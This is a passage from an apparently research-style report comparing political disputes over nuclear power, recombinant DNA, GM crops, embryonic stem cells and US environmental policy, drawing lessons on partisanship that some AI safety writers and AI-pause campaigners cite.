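The first is how open a state is to new demands. A state is more open if it has many parties, a legislature independent of the government, interest groups that compete freely for influence, and workable ways to build a majority for a new policy. The second is the state's capacity to carry out policy, which is greater where administration is centralized, the government has strong control over the economy, and the courts are less independent. Open states should draw opponents into elections, hearings and lobbying,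 while closed states should push them toward site occupations and mass protest.

| Country | Openness | Capacity | Expected tactics | Access gained | Policy gains | Pressure to change the political system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Work within institutions | Much | Much | Little |
| United States | Open | Weak | Work within institutions | Much | Little | Little |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little | Little | Much |
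| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Little | Little | Much |

A government with weak capacity cannot easily deliver reforms or impose its own plans. American activists could therefore win hearings without winning a new national policy, but judges, states and private utilities could also hold up the official program. West Germany had built 72% of its planned nuclear share by 1988, against 103% in France.

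Sweden shows how opposition to nuclear power can affect party politics in an open system with strong capacity. The Centre Party, a rural party allied with the center-right, took up the cause, and its leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, became prime minister in 1976. His coalition partners wanted more reactors, and he resigned over the dispute in 1978. After a referendum in 1980, parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010, but it later abandoned that plan. The dispute cut across the usual divide between left and right because the Social Democrats had been the main builders of the nuclear program.

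Critics accept that institutions matter but think Kitschelt used them to explain too much. Honda objects that formal structures hardly change from year to year, while movements rise and fall. The French movement was the most active in Europe around 1978 but had almost disappeared a few years later, after the Socialists took office in 1981 and kept building reactors. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, calls the concept too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics in three of the four countries.

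Many explanations fit a comparison of only four countries. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 countries and concluded that public opinion, conflict among elites and the movement's goal mattered alongside institutions. Danish activists only had to stop their government from starting a nuclear program, while West German activists had to stop one on which companies and officials had already spent heavily.

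Koopmans and Duyvendak add that public opinion may follow policy. In 1978, slightly more French people thought the risks of nuclear power unacceptable than thought it worthwhile, while Danes leaned slightly the other way. By 1987, with France's reactors built and Denmark's plans dropped, France had a narrow pro-nuclear majority and Denmark had an anti-nuclear majority of 49 points. People seem to have accepted whatever had become hard to change. But Italy fits this account poorly. Its voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, after Chernobyl, and the government then closed the remaining plants.

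### The German Greens

In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in southwestern Germany, with help from French activists across the Rhine. The utility never built the reactor. All the parties in the federal parliament supported nuclear power at the time, so opponents had nobody to vote for. In 1980 they joined with peace, feminist and other environmental groups to found the Greens. Under proportional representation a party needed only 5% of the national vote to win seats, and in 1983 the Greens won their first with 5.6%.

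German opposition was therefore much closer to a cleavage, as Bartolini and Mair defined it, than American opposition was. The Greens gave it an organization that outlived each local campaign. Their voters were disproportionately young and well educated, which gave the party a social base, and the badge with a smiling sun and the words "Nuclear Energy? No, Thanks" showed which side a person was on. But nuclear power was only one part of that identity. The Greens belonged to the New Left side of the broader European divide that Bornschier and colleagues describe, and one technology probably could not have sustained a party for forty years.

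Other parties had to respond. The Social Democrats came out against the Wackersdorf plant in 1984, and after Chernobyl their party congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. They formed a national government with the Greens in 1998, agreed a phase-out with the utilities in 2000 and passed it into law in 2002.

Chancellor Angela Merkel's center-right government extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and within months Merkel had closed the oldest reactors and won a large parliamentary majority for closing the rest by the end of 2022. The accident explains the timing, but the policy resembled one that the Social Democrats and Greens had passed nine years earlier, and most Germans already disliked nuclear power. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the government kept the last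 three reactors running for a few more months, and they closed on April 15, 2023. By then the Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who had voted for the phase-out in 2011, were objecting to it, so agreement among the parties had lasted about a decade.

### The American partisan gap

Republicans have generally supported nuclear power more than Democrats since Gallup began asking about it in 1994. The size of the gap depends on what pollsters ask. The table combines Gallup's 2019 poll, its *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), and Pew Research Center's 2025 report and *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026).

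| Question | Poll | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor using nuclear energy | Gallup 2019 | 65% | 42% | 23 |
| | Gallup 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Favor more nuclear plants | Pew 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| | Pew 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Government should encourage nuclear power | Pew 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| | Pew 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 |
| Country should put more emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup 2026 | 52% | 42% | 10 |

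In spring 2025 Gallup measured a partisan gap of 28 points and Pew one of 17. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as its supporters, whereas Gallup's 2019 and 2025 figures leave them out. This probably isn't the main reason the results differ, because in the poll tables from Gallup (2026) the gap is 9 points without leaners and 10 with them. Question wording seems to matter more.

The evidence that the partisan gap has grown is weak. A rise from 23 to 28 points between two polls of about 1,000 people is within sampling error. Pew found a clearer increase when it asked about government encouragement of nuclear power, but almost none when it asked about building plants, because support for building them rose by about 15 points in each party. For most of this period, Americans were divided over nuclear power but did not polarize further.

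The partisan gap on nuclear power is also small compared with those on other energy issues. Pew's 2025 survey found gaps of 52 points on offshore drilling and 50 on coal mining. Men and women differed more over nuclear power than the parties did, with 74% of men and 44% of women favoring more plants. Energy doesn't seem to matter much to voters either. Its cost and availability ranked among the least worrying issues Gallup asked about in 2025, with little difference between the parties.

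### Why opposition weakened

Climate change gave some environmentalists a reason to reconsider nuclear power. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of people who favored more plants said that nuclear power was clean or low in carbon, while 44% of those opposed cited safety. Energy prices probably affected support too. In Gallup's polls, support peaked at 62% in 2010, when oil was expensive, fell to 44% in 2016, during an oil glut, and was back at 61% in 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 also raised concern about depending on foreign fuel.

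Politicians of both parties moved in the same direction. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, and President Biden signed it that July. It cut licensing fees for advanced reactors, sped up some reviews and required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear power. Donald Trump issued four executive orders in 2025 to expand nuclear capacity. Democrats and Republicans who took their cues from party leaders therefore heard much the same message.

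States have also been lifting their old restrictions. Wisconsin went first, in 2016, and Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia followed by 2022, according to the Department of Energy. Illinois and New Jersey, both with Democratic governors, have since done the same. New Jersey's old law required a federally approved method of waste disposal that no company could provide, while the new one accepts safe storage that meets federal rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). GAIN, a federal program that supports the industry, counted 12 states that still had restrictions in December 2025, seven of which had pursued changes (*State Activities in Nuclear Overview*, 2025).

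AI is the newest source of demand. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have pledged support for a large increase in nuclear power, partly to supply data centers, which now also face local opposition. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy power from Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which had closed in 2019, if its owner could restart it.

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 53% of Americans opposed building a nuclear reactor in their area and 45% were in favor, a much narrower gap than in 2001, when 63% were opposed and 34% were in favor. Democrats are divided. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul raised the state's target for nuclear power from 1 gigawatt to 5, while the Democrat who chairs the state senate's energy committee planned a bill to halt nuclear projects for two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

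## Genetic engineering, 1973 to 2026: three disputes with different outcomes

Disputes over nuclear power took a different course in each country, and genetic engineering shows that disputes over closely related science can also turn out differently within one country. In the 1970s, Americans argued about whether moving genes between species was safe, and the argument faded without dividing the parties. Opposition to genetically modified (GM) crops halted new approvals in Europe for more than five years. In the United States it won only a weak labeling law, and the two parties' voters hardly differed in their views of the crops. Research on embryonic stem cells divided American politicians and voters by party within a few years.

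### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 researchers in California put a frog gene into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The work suggested that bacteria could one day make insulin, but also that a bacterium carrying a gene from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or put genes from animal viruses into them.

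About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975 and agreed to resume recombinant DNA research under safeguards. The organizers kept the agenda narrow. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), the virologist David Baltimore opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Critics have since called these limits undemocratic, with some reason. But they also confined the official debate to whether an organism could escape and make people ill, a question that experience could help answer.

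The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, published its safety guidelines on June 23, 1976. They assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. Some experiments also had to use weakened strains of bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. Scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH director Donald Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law partly because the agency could revise them more easily.

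On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a packed hearing about a P3 laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had fought the university for years over land and parking, and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard. His supporters lived in an industrial district where people were used to breathing factory emissions. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci and his allies turned a question of research policy into one of public health. Massachusetts cities had broad powers over public health, so the council could act without waiting for Congress.

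Two weeks later the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three more. The moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a report from the time, though later accounts often describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, had campaigned against the laboratory, so it had no obvious reason to understate the victory.

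The council also appointed a review board of residents, among them clerical workers, physicians and neighborhood leaders, to study the risks. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines and extra local rules. Vellucci proposed a complete ban instead and lost. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed unanimously, according to The Harvard Crimson. It prohibited P4 experiments and created a city committee to oversee the rest.

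Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, and none became law. By 1979 the feared accidents had not happened. The NIH eased its rules for work with *E. coli* in January of that year, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) told Congress that many people now thought the early estimates of risk were exaggerated.

The prospect of jobs and tax revenue also changed minds. Cambridge had been losing factories for decades, and a 1980 ballot measure limited the property taxes that Massachusetts cities could collect. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, chose Cambridge that year partly because the city had already been through its dispute over the research. In an internal document, the company noted that "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities." Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighboring Somerville,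 which had no rules, and gave up when officials there seemed ready to ban the research. In 1982, according to the company's chief executive, Vellucci told him privately before a hearing, "I'm going to roast you," but added that he wanted the company in Cambridge for its jobs and taxes.

The rules stayed in place after the dispute ended. By 2024, ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted rules of their own. The industry often encouraged them to, because investors preferred a known permit process to the risk of sudden public protest.

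Neither party ever had much reason to take a side. Cambridge elected its council without party labels. Raymond Flynn, the politician who took up the issue in Boston, was a populist who had opposed busing to integrate schools, while many of the scientists raising the alarm came from the antiwar left. The Genetics Institute blamed both "left wing radicals" and "conservative politicians" for the controversy.

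### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

Green parties and environmental groups in Europe began asking for rules on genetic engineering in the 1980s, when most people had barely heard of it. The European Union (EU) adopted its first law on releasing genetically modified (GM) organisms in 1990. Public opinion became important only after 1996, when GM soybeans began arriving from the United States. American exporters mixed them with ordinary soybeans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them.

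In March of that year, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had spent years telling the public that beef was safe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but the admission gave people a reason to doubt officials who now told them that GM food was safe too. In February 1997, the announcement of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, brought more unfriendly coverage of genetics.

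Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. BSE more likely made people receptive to the campaigns and press coverage that followed than caused the increase directly. The first of these surveys took place in autumn 1996, months after the British announcement, so the starting figures already included any immediate shock. As with protest after Chernobyl, the organizations that could make use of the event already existed.

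The campaigns were smaller than those of the nuclear movement, and apparently no demonstration drew tens of thousands of people. Activists blocked ships, occupied company offices and destroyed crops in test fields. Companies and researchers started 264 field trials in the EU in 1997 and only 56 in 2002. In Austria, about 1.2 million people, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food in April 1997.

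Campaigners could target supermarkets without relying on any political party. Friends of the Earth and other groups leafleted shoppers and pressed retailers to remove GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, agreed in March 1998, and the other major British supermarkets followed by the spring of 1999. Early GM crops helped farmers control weeds and insects but offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower costs. A retailer therefore lost almost nothing by dropping them and could lose customers by being the last to do so. Monsanto, the American company that sold the soybeans, spent about $5 million on advertising in Europe in 1998 without reversing the trend.

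Governments then used the EU's voting rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had approved a GM maize in January 1997 over the objections of most member states, and Austria and Luxembourg responded by banning it on their territory. The last approvals before the moratorium came in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and on tracing GM ingredients. A proposal needed 62 of the ministers' 87 weighted votes, so 26 votes could stop it. The five countries had:

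3 (Denmark) + 10 (France) + 5 (Greece) + 10 (Italy) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30 votes

The Commission could still have approved crops when ministers reached no decision, but it chose not to. This de facto moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved an insect-resistant sweet corn after new labeling rules had taken effect. During the moratorium, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then food companies had organized their supply chains to avoid GM ingredients. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, and American farmers grew more than 70 million.

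### Why American opposition stayed outside the parties

American farmers planted GM crops quickly, and federal officials saw no need for a new law. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided to treat foods from GM plants much like other foods and did not require labels. Presidents of both parties kept that approach, and farm-state Democrats and Republicans defended it. Opponents of GM crops therefore had no obvious ally in Washington.

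The parties gave voters no clear cue either. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM foods were worse for people's health than other foods. The question divided the country almost evenly, but not along party lines. Some people distrusted Monsanto and others disliked tampering with nature or God's creation, and both feelings were found in both parties. Only 16% of Americans said they cared a great deal about the issue.

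Campaigners asked for labels on GM food instead of a ban. Labeling sounded modest and was popular, with 93% of Americans in favor in a 2013 *New York Times* poll. But such figures are weak evidence of concern. When the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk surveyed Americans in January 2015, about 80% supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is in nearly all food. Roughly the same share wanted labels on GM food.

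This support shrank when opponents campaigned. California's Proposition 37, a 2012 labeling initiative, led by a wide margin in September. Food and seed companies then spent about $46 million telling voters it would raise grocery bills, while supporters spent about $9 million. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote. Washington voters rejected a similar measure in 2013, and Oregon's lost by 837 votes in 2014.

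Vermont's legislature passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically engineered food, due to take effect on July 1, 2016. The state had some 600,000 people, but its law could affect packaging nationwide because manufacturers found it awkward to print separate boxes for Vermont. Several large companies began labeling everywhere, and the industry asked Congress to preempt Vermont's law and any others like it.

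In 2015 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have blocked state labeling laws and left labeling voluntary. 45 Democrats voted for it, but most of the party voted against it. Politicians were somewhat divided by party, but voters didn't follow them, probably because few had noticed. The next year, a compromise from a Kansas Republican and a Michigan Democrat passed the Senate by 63 votes to 30 and the House by 306 to 117, and President Obama signed it on July 29, 2016. It required disclosure but let companies use a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, and it overrode Vermont's law four weeks after that law took effect. Opponents had won a national rule, but it was weaker than the state law it replaced.

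### Gene editing and the EU's new rules

European law still treated GM crops as a special category when breeders learned to edit a plant's own genes. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants edited this way fell under the existing GMO legislation. The Commission proposed separate rules for them in 2023. Parliament approved the final text on June 17, 2026, and the rules entered into force on July 16. According to the Commission, they will apply from July 17, 2028, and the old law covers these plants until then. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, calls this the most radical change to EU GMO law in three decades.

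The regulation covers plants with targeted changes to their own DNA or with genes from plants they could have crossed with. It sorts them into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could have arisen through conventional breeding. They are exempt from most GMO rules, and only the seed bags need labels. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment, authorization and labels, and member states may ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce known insecticides cannot enter Category 1, so the traits behind much of the original dispute stay under the strict rules. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

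Votes in Parliament do not divide simply between left and right. The table compares two votes held since the 2024 elections. The first, recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*, was on an objection to a GM maize. The second, recorded in HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), was on an amendment to the gene-editing rules. The amendment failed by 269 votes to 357. Because the second vote covered only one amendment, it is only a rough guide to each group's view of the whole law.

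| Political group | For the objection to GM maize | For the gene-editing amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The Left | 100% | 95% |
| Greens | 100% | 87% |
| Socialists and Democrats (center-left) | 90% | 68% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 41% | 16% |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 35% | 5% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 79% | 27% |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 82% | 22% |

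Most members of the two groups to the right of the European People's Party sided with the Greens in opposing the maize but voted against them on gene editing. Silvia Sardone, speaking for the Patriots, said the group still opposed GMOs but that the new techniques were "entirely different," according to *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg* (Meunier, 2026), an article in a French outlet that campaigns against deregulation. A smaller far-right group, Europe of Sovereign Nations, backed the amendment by 22 votes to 2. After thirty years of argument, opposition to GM crops still unites parties that would be unlikely to ally on immigration or taxes.

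The dispute has moved to the courts. TASR's *PM Fico* reports that Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, announced a challenge on September 2, 2026. The campaign site GMWatch reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that the Slovak case and a separate one by German organic plant breeders appeared on the EU courts' website later that month.

### Embryonic stem cells

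Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to replace tissue lost to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Scientists obtained the cells by destroying embryos a few days old, usually left over from fertility treatment. For anyone who believed that human life deserves protection from the moment of conception, this was the same wrong as abortion.

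Opponents of human embryonic stem cell research did not have to build a movement, because the Catholic Church, evangelical leaders and antiabortion groups had mailing lists, lobbyists and a place in the Republican coalition before scientists isolated the cells. Since 1996, Congress's annual spending bills had barred federal money for research in which embryos are destroyed. George W. Bush still had to decide whether the government could pay for work on cells that others had already extracted with private money.

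On August 9, 2001, President Bush announced that federal money could fund embryonic stem cell research, but only on cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that existed by that day. This compromise allowed some funding without encouraging further destruction of embryos, and private research stayed legal. Bush said more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 proved usable, and scientists and patient groups asked Congress to allow funding for newer lines.

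The Senate passed a bill to do so in July 2006 by 63 votes to 37, with support from 43 of the 44 Democrats (98%) and 19 of the 55 Republicans (35%). Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Democrats won control of Congress that November and passed a similar bill in 2007, which Bush vetoed in June.

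Those votes also show that politicians who opposed abortion did not always oppose the research. Several Republicans who opposed abortion supported it, including Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, who argued that an embryo in a freezer was not the same as one in a womb. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, also campaigned for it. Illness affects families in both parties, which probably kept the partisan gap smaller.

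Voters were less divided by party than senators were. In a 2009 Pew survey, about seven in ten Democrats and four in ten Republicans favored federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. That gap of roughly 30 points is about half the 63-point gap in the Senate vote, but far larger than any partisan gap pollsters found on GM food. It is hard to tell from surveys how many people adopted their party's view and how many reasoned from their view of abortion. The two influences reinforced each other, because the parties' voters were by then already divided over abortion.

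Supporters of the research used a state ballot to get around the federal restriction. In November 2004 California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion to fund stem cell research. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the state's Republican governor, endorsed it, and it won 59% of the vote. In the earlier disputes, opponents of a technology had been the ones using cities, states and ballots.

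The conflict then lost urgency. In 2007 scientists in Japan and Wisconsin turned human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which gave researchers an alternative that did not require an embryo. Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009, although Congress still banned federal funding for the destruction of embryos. These changes made the question of what an embryo is owed matter less in practice but did not settle it, and the parties went on fighting about abortion.

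### Allies, older disputes and remedies

| Dispute | Who carried the opposition | Older dispute it joined | Main remedy sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | Scientists, city politicians, residents | Universities against their neighbors | Containment and local oversight |
| GM crops, EU | Environmental and consumer groups, some farmers | Food safety after BSE, corporate power over farming | Bans and labels |
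| GM food, US | Organic and consumer groups | Consumers' right to know | Labels |
| Embryonic stem cells, US | Churches and antiabortion groups | Abortion | Limits on federal funding |

There are too few cases, and too many of their differences occur together, to say for certain which difference mattered most. Part of the explanation may be that moral disputes divide parties and safety disputes do not, because regulators can negotiate over filters and labels but not over whether an embryo is a person. But recombinant DNA had moral critics too. Protesters at a National Academy of Sciences forum in 1977 chanted "we will not be cloned," and some objected to altering the order of nature. These critics had no organization inside either party, and politicians could ignore them with little political risk.

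Other countries offer a better test, since the embryo raises the same moral question everywhere. In December 2000, Britain's House of Commons voted 366 to 174 to extend embryo research to stem cells, and the parties let their members vote as they wished, as they usually do on abortion. In Germany, some Greens who worried about eugenics sided with Christian Democrats who wanted to protect embryos, and in 2002 parliament allowed research only on imported cell lines created before that year. So the moral question alone doesn't explain the American party divide. This fits Karol's account of party coalitions, because the Republican coalition already included a group that cared about embryos, while neither party had a comparable group that cared as much about genetically modified soybeans.

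The campaigns against GM crops are the main evidence that opponents of a technology do not always need a political party's support, and some campaigners for a pause in AI development have taken them as a model. In Britain, Tony Blair's Labour government supported GM crops, yet supermarkets removed GM ingredients and companies agreed to delay commercial planting. Opponents did not need the governing party's help because public concern was strong and shoppers could punish retailers directly.

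The argument is weaker for the moratorium itself. Greens sat in the French, German and Italian governments in the late 1990s, and France and Italy supplied 20 of the 30 votes that blocked approvals. European campaigners did not need a majority party, but they benefited from having small parties in government and from a rule that let a minority of countries block approvals. American campaigners had neither advantage, and although they could win in Vermont, where they needed only one legislature, they had few committed allies to defend the result once the industry took the question to Congress.

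## Climate and environmental policy in the United States, 1970 to 2025

Unlike American critics of GM food, environmentalists won the support of nearly the whole Democratic Party, but they lost that of nearly the whole Republican Party. They fought mostly over rules for technologies already in wide use, such as coal plants and gasoline engines, rather than over stopping a new one. Even so, writers on AI safety cite this polarization more than any other case as the outcome to avoid. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass without making the cause more popular.

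### From near-unanimous votes to party-line votes

The Clean Air Act of 1970 passed the Senate by 73 votes to 0 and the House by 374 to 1, according to the Natural Resources Council of Maine, an environmental group. Two years later President Nixon, a Republican, vetoed the Clean Water Act because of its $24 billion cost, and Congress overrode the veto. Republicans cast 17 of the 52 Senate votes and 96 of the 247 House votes for the override, according to Simon's *The Bipartisan Beginnings of the Clean Water Act*. As late as 1990, amendments to the Clean Air Act passed the Senate by 89 votes to 10 and the House by 401 to 25.

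Votes on less popular measures were closer. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group founded in 1970, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote the way it wants. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) used these scores to track the parties from 1969 to 2016. Democrats scored somewhat higher from the start, but most members had mixed records. Many southern and western Democrats voted against the League's position, and some northeastern Republicans voted for it. The gap between the parties then widened gradually in both chambers.

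By 2016, scores for House members' environmental records averaged 5% among Republicans and 94% among Democrats, according to Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*. The next year, Senate Republicans averaged 1% and Senate Democrats 93%, according to Mother Jones' *Congress Just Got a Whole Lot of F's on Their Environmental Report* (2018).

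These scores probably exaggerate the gap. The League of Conservation Voters usually leaves out measures on which nearly everyone agrees, according to its *2025 Scorecard Report*. That year it also scored a bill on voter registration and counted the Republican budget bill twice. However, *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change* (Egan and Mullin, 2023) found nearly the widest possible division in House votes on climate legislation alone.

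Voters divided later than politicians did. From the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, Democrats were typically only about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want more spending on environmental protection, according to Gallup. The party gap in Congress became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994, and the gap among voters began to widen in the late 1990s. Carmines and Stimson's account of issue evolution predicts this order.

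The parties' voters started out even closer together on climate change. The table combines Gallup figures from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) with those from *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, Gallup's report on its March 2026 poll.

| View | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of global warming have already begun | 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
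| | 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| | 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |
| Warming is mainly due to human activity | 2001 | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| | 2008 | 40% | 72% | 32 |
| | 2016 | 43% | 84% | 41 |
| | 2026 | 28% | 90% | 62 |

The 1997 gap is within sampling error, but the later gaps are far outside it. The parties' voters also moved at different times. Between 2001 and 2010, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 53% to 31%, while the Democratic share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. Since then, the Democratic share has risen by 22 points, and the Republican share has risen and fallen back. Explaining how the split began therefore requires explaining why Republicans became more skeptical in the 2000s.

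Pew finds a slightly narrower gap of 54 points, with 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans saying human activity is the main cause of climate change (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). Pew also offers "no solid evidence" and "not sure" as answers, and 42% of Republicans choose one of them, which probably explains why its figures are lower than Gallup's. Republicans also differ by age on policy, with 48% of those under 30 saying the federal government is doing too little about climate change, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

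Republican and Democratic voters also give climate change different priority. In 2026, 6% of Republicans told Gallup that they worried a great deal about it, a record low. According to Egan and Mullin, Republicans consistently ranked it last among 13 national problems in Pew surveys from 2007 to 2022, while a growing share of Democrats called it a top priority. Republican politicians therefore risk little with their own voters by opposing climate policy, less than Democrats risk by neglecting it.

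### Party coalitions

One explanation for the split in Congress is that the parties came to represent different places. As white Southerners left the Democratic Party, the southern share of Republicans in Congress rose from 16% in 1971–72 to 45% in 2015–16. Republicans also came to represent more areas that depended on energy, mining and farming.

Karol tested whether geography had caused the split by comparing senators from opposite parties who represented the same state. If geography had been the cause, their votes should have stayed fairly similar. But the gap between them was about as wide as the gap between the parties in the Senate as a whole throughout the period, so geography can account for only a small part of the change.

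Karol puts more weight on the groups in each party's coalition. In 1976 the League of Conservation Voters called the Republican president, Gerald Ford, "hopeless" but did not endorse his opponent, Jimmy Carter. In 1980 it endorsed Carter against Ronald Reagan, and it has backed every Democratic nominee since. The Sierra Club joined it in backing Democratic nominees in 1984. Oil and gas donors shifted toward Republicans, giving them 62% of their contributions in 1990, when Democrats controlled Congress, and a much larger share later.

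It is hard to tell from donations and endorsements whether environmental groups influenced politicians' positions or responded to them, because groups support politicians who already agree with them. The League of Conservation Voters endorsed Carter after Reagan had sided with the "Sagebrush Rebellion", a western movement for more development on federal land, so environmental groups' ties to the Democrats were partly a response to a change among Republicans. Once those ties existed, though, Republicans had less to gain from voting for environmental laws, since the groups would probably endorse their opponents anyway.

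### Industry-funded doubt and fear of regulation

Dunlap and colleagues put much of the blame on a campaign to make people doubt climate science. They describe a network of fossil fuel companies, business associations, conservative think tanks and media, and a few scientists who disputed the consensus. The campaign intensified after Barack Obama's election in 2008, when conservative donors also funded groups in the Tea Party, a movement against Obama's policies. The share of Americans who told Gallup that most scientists believed global warming was occurring fell from 65% in 2008 to 52% in 2010.

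The timing fits the explanation, but in the same two years the economy was in a deep recession and Democrats in Congress were trying to pass a climate law. Between 2008 and 2010, the share of people who said that the effects of warming had begun dropped from 42% to 29% among Republicans and from 76% to 70% among Democrats. The drop among Democrats suggests that something besides party loyalty was affecting opinion.

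McCright and Dunlap also stress conservative reaction to regulation, especially international regulation. Limits on greenhouse gases meant new taxes or rules for much of the economy, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have made such limits binding under a treaty. People who opposed these limits had a motive to doubt that climate change was a problem. Republicans already objected to regulation more than Democrats did, which helps explain why they became the skeptical party.

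But Democrats had doubts about the Kyoto Protocol too. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never asked the Senate to ratify Kyoto. And in Pew's 2026 survey, 54% of Republican voters supported American participation in international efforts on climate change. Fear of regulation probably explains the behavior of conservative organizations and politicians better than that of ordinary Republicans.

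### Reaction against Democratic politicians

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues instead that Republican voters changed their minds in reaction to Democratic politicians' calls for action on climate change, which the news reported. Party cues can thus also lead voters to reject a view because the other party holds it.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into two measures of climate skepticism, a quarterly one for 2001 to 2014 and an annual one for 1986 to 2014. They used software to analyze news coverage and measure party cues and other possible influences on opinion, then examined how these influences and skepticism moved together. Cues from party elites were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans, and cues from Democrats mattered most.

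These data cover at most 56 quarters or 29 years, which are few observations for separating influences that often rose together. For example, when Democrats proposed a climate law, they appeared in the news more often, and the law's opponents also campaigned harder. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment gives better evidence that cues can change opinions, but the participants were not a representative sample, and seeing a cue once in a survey is very different from following the news for years.

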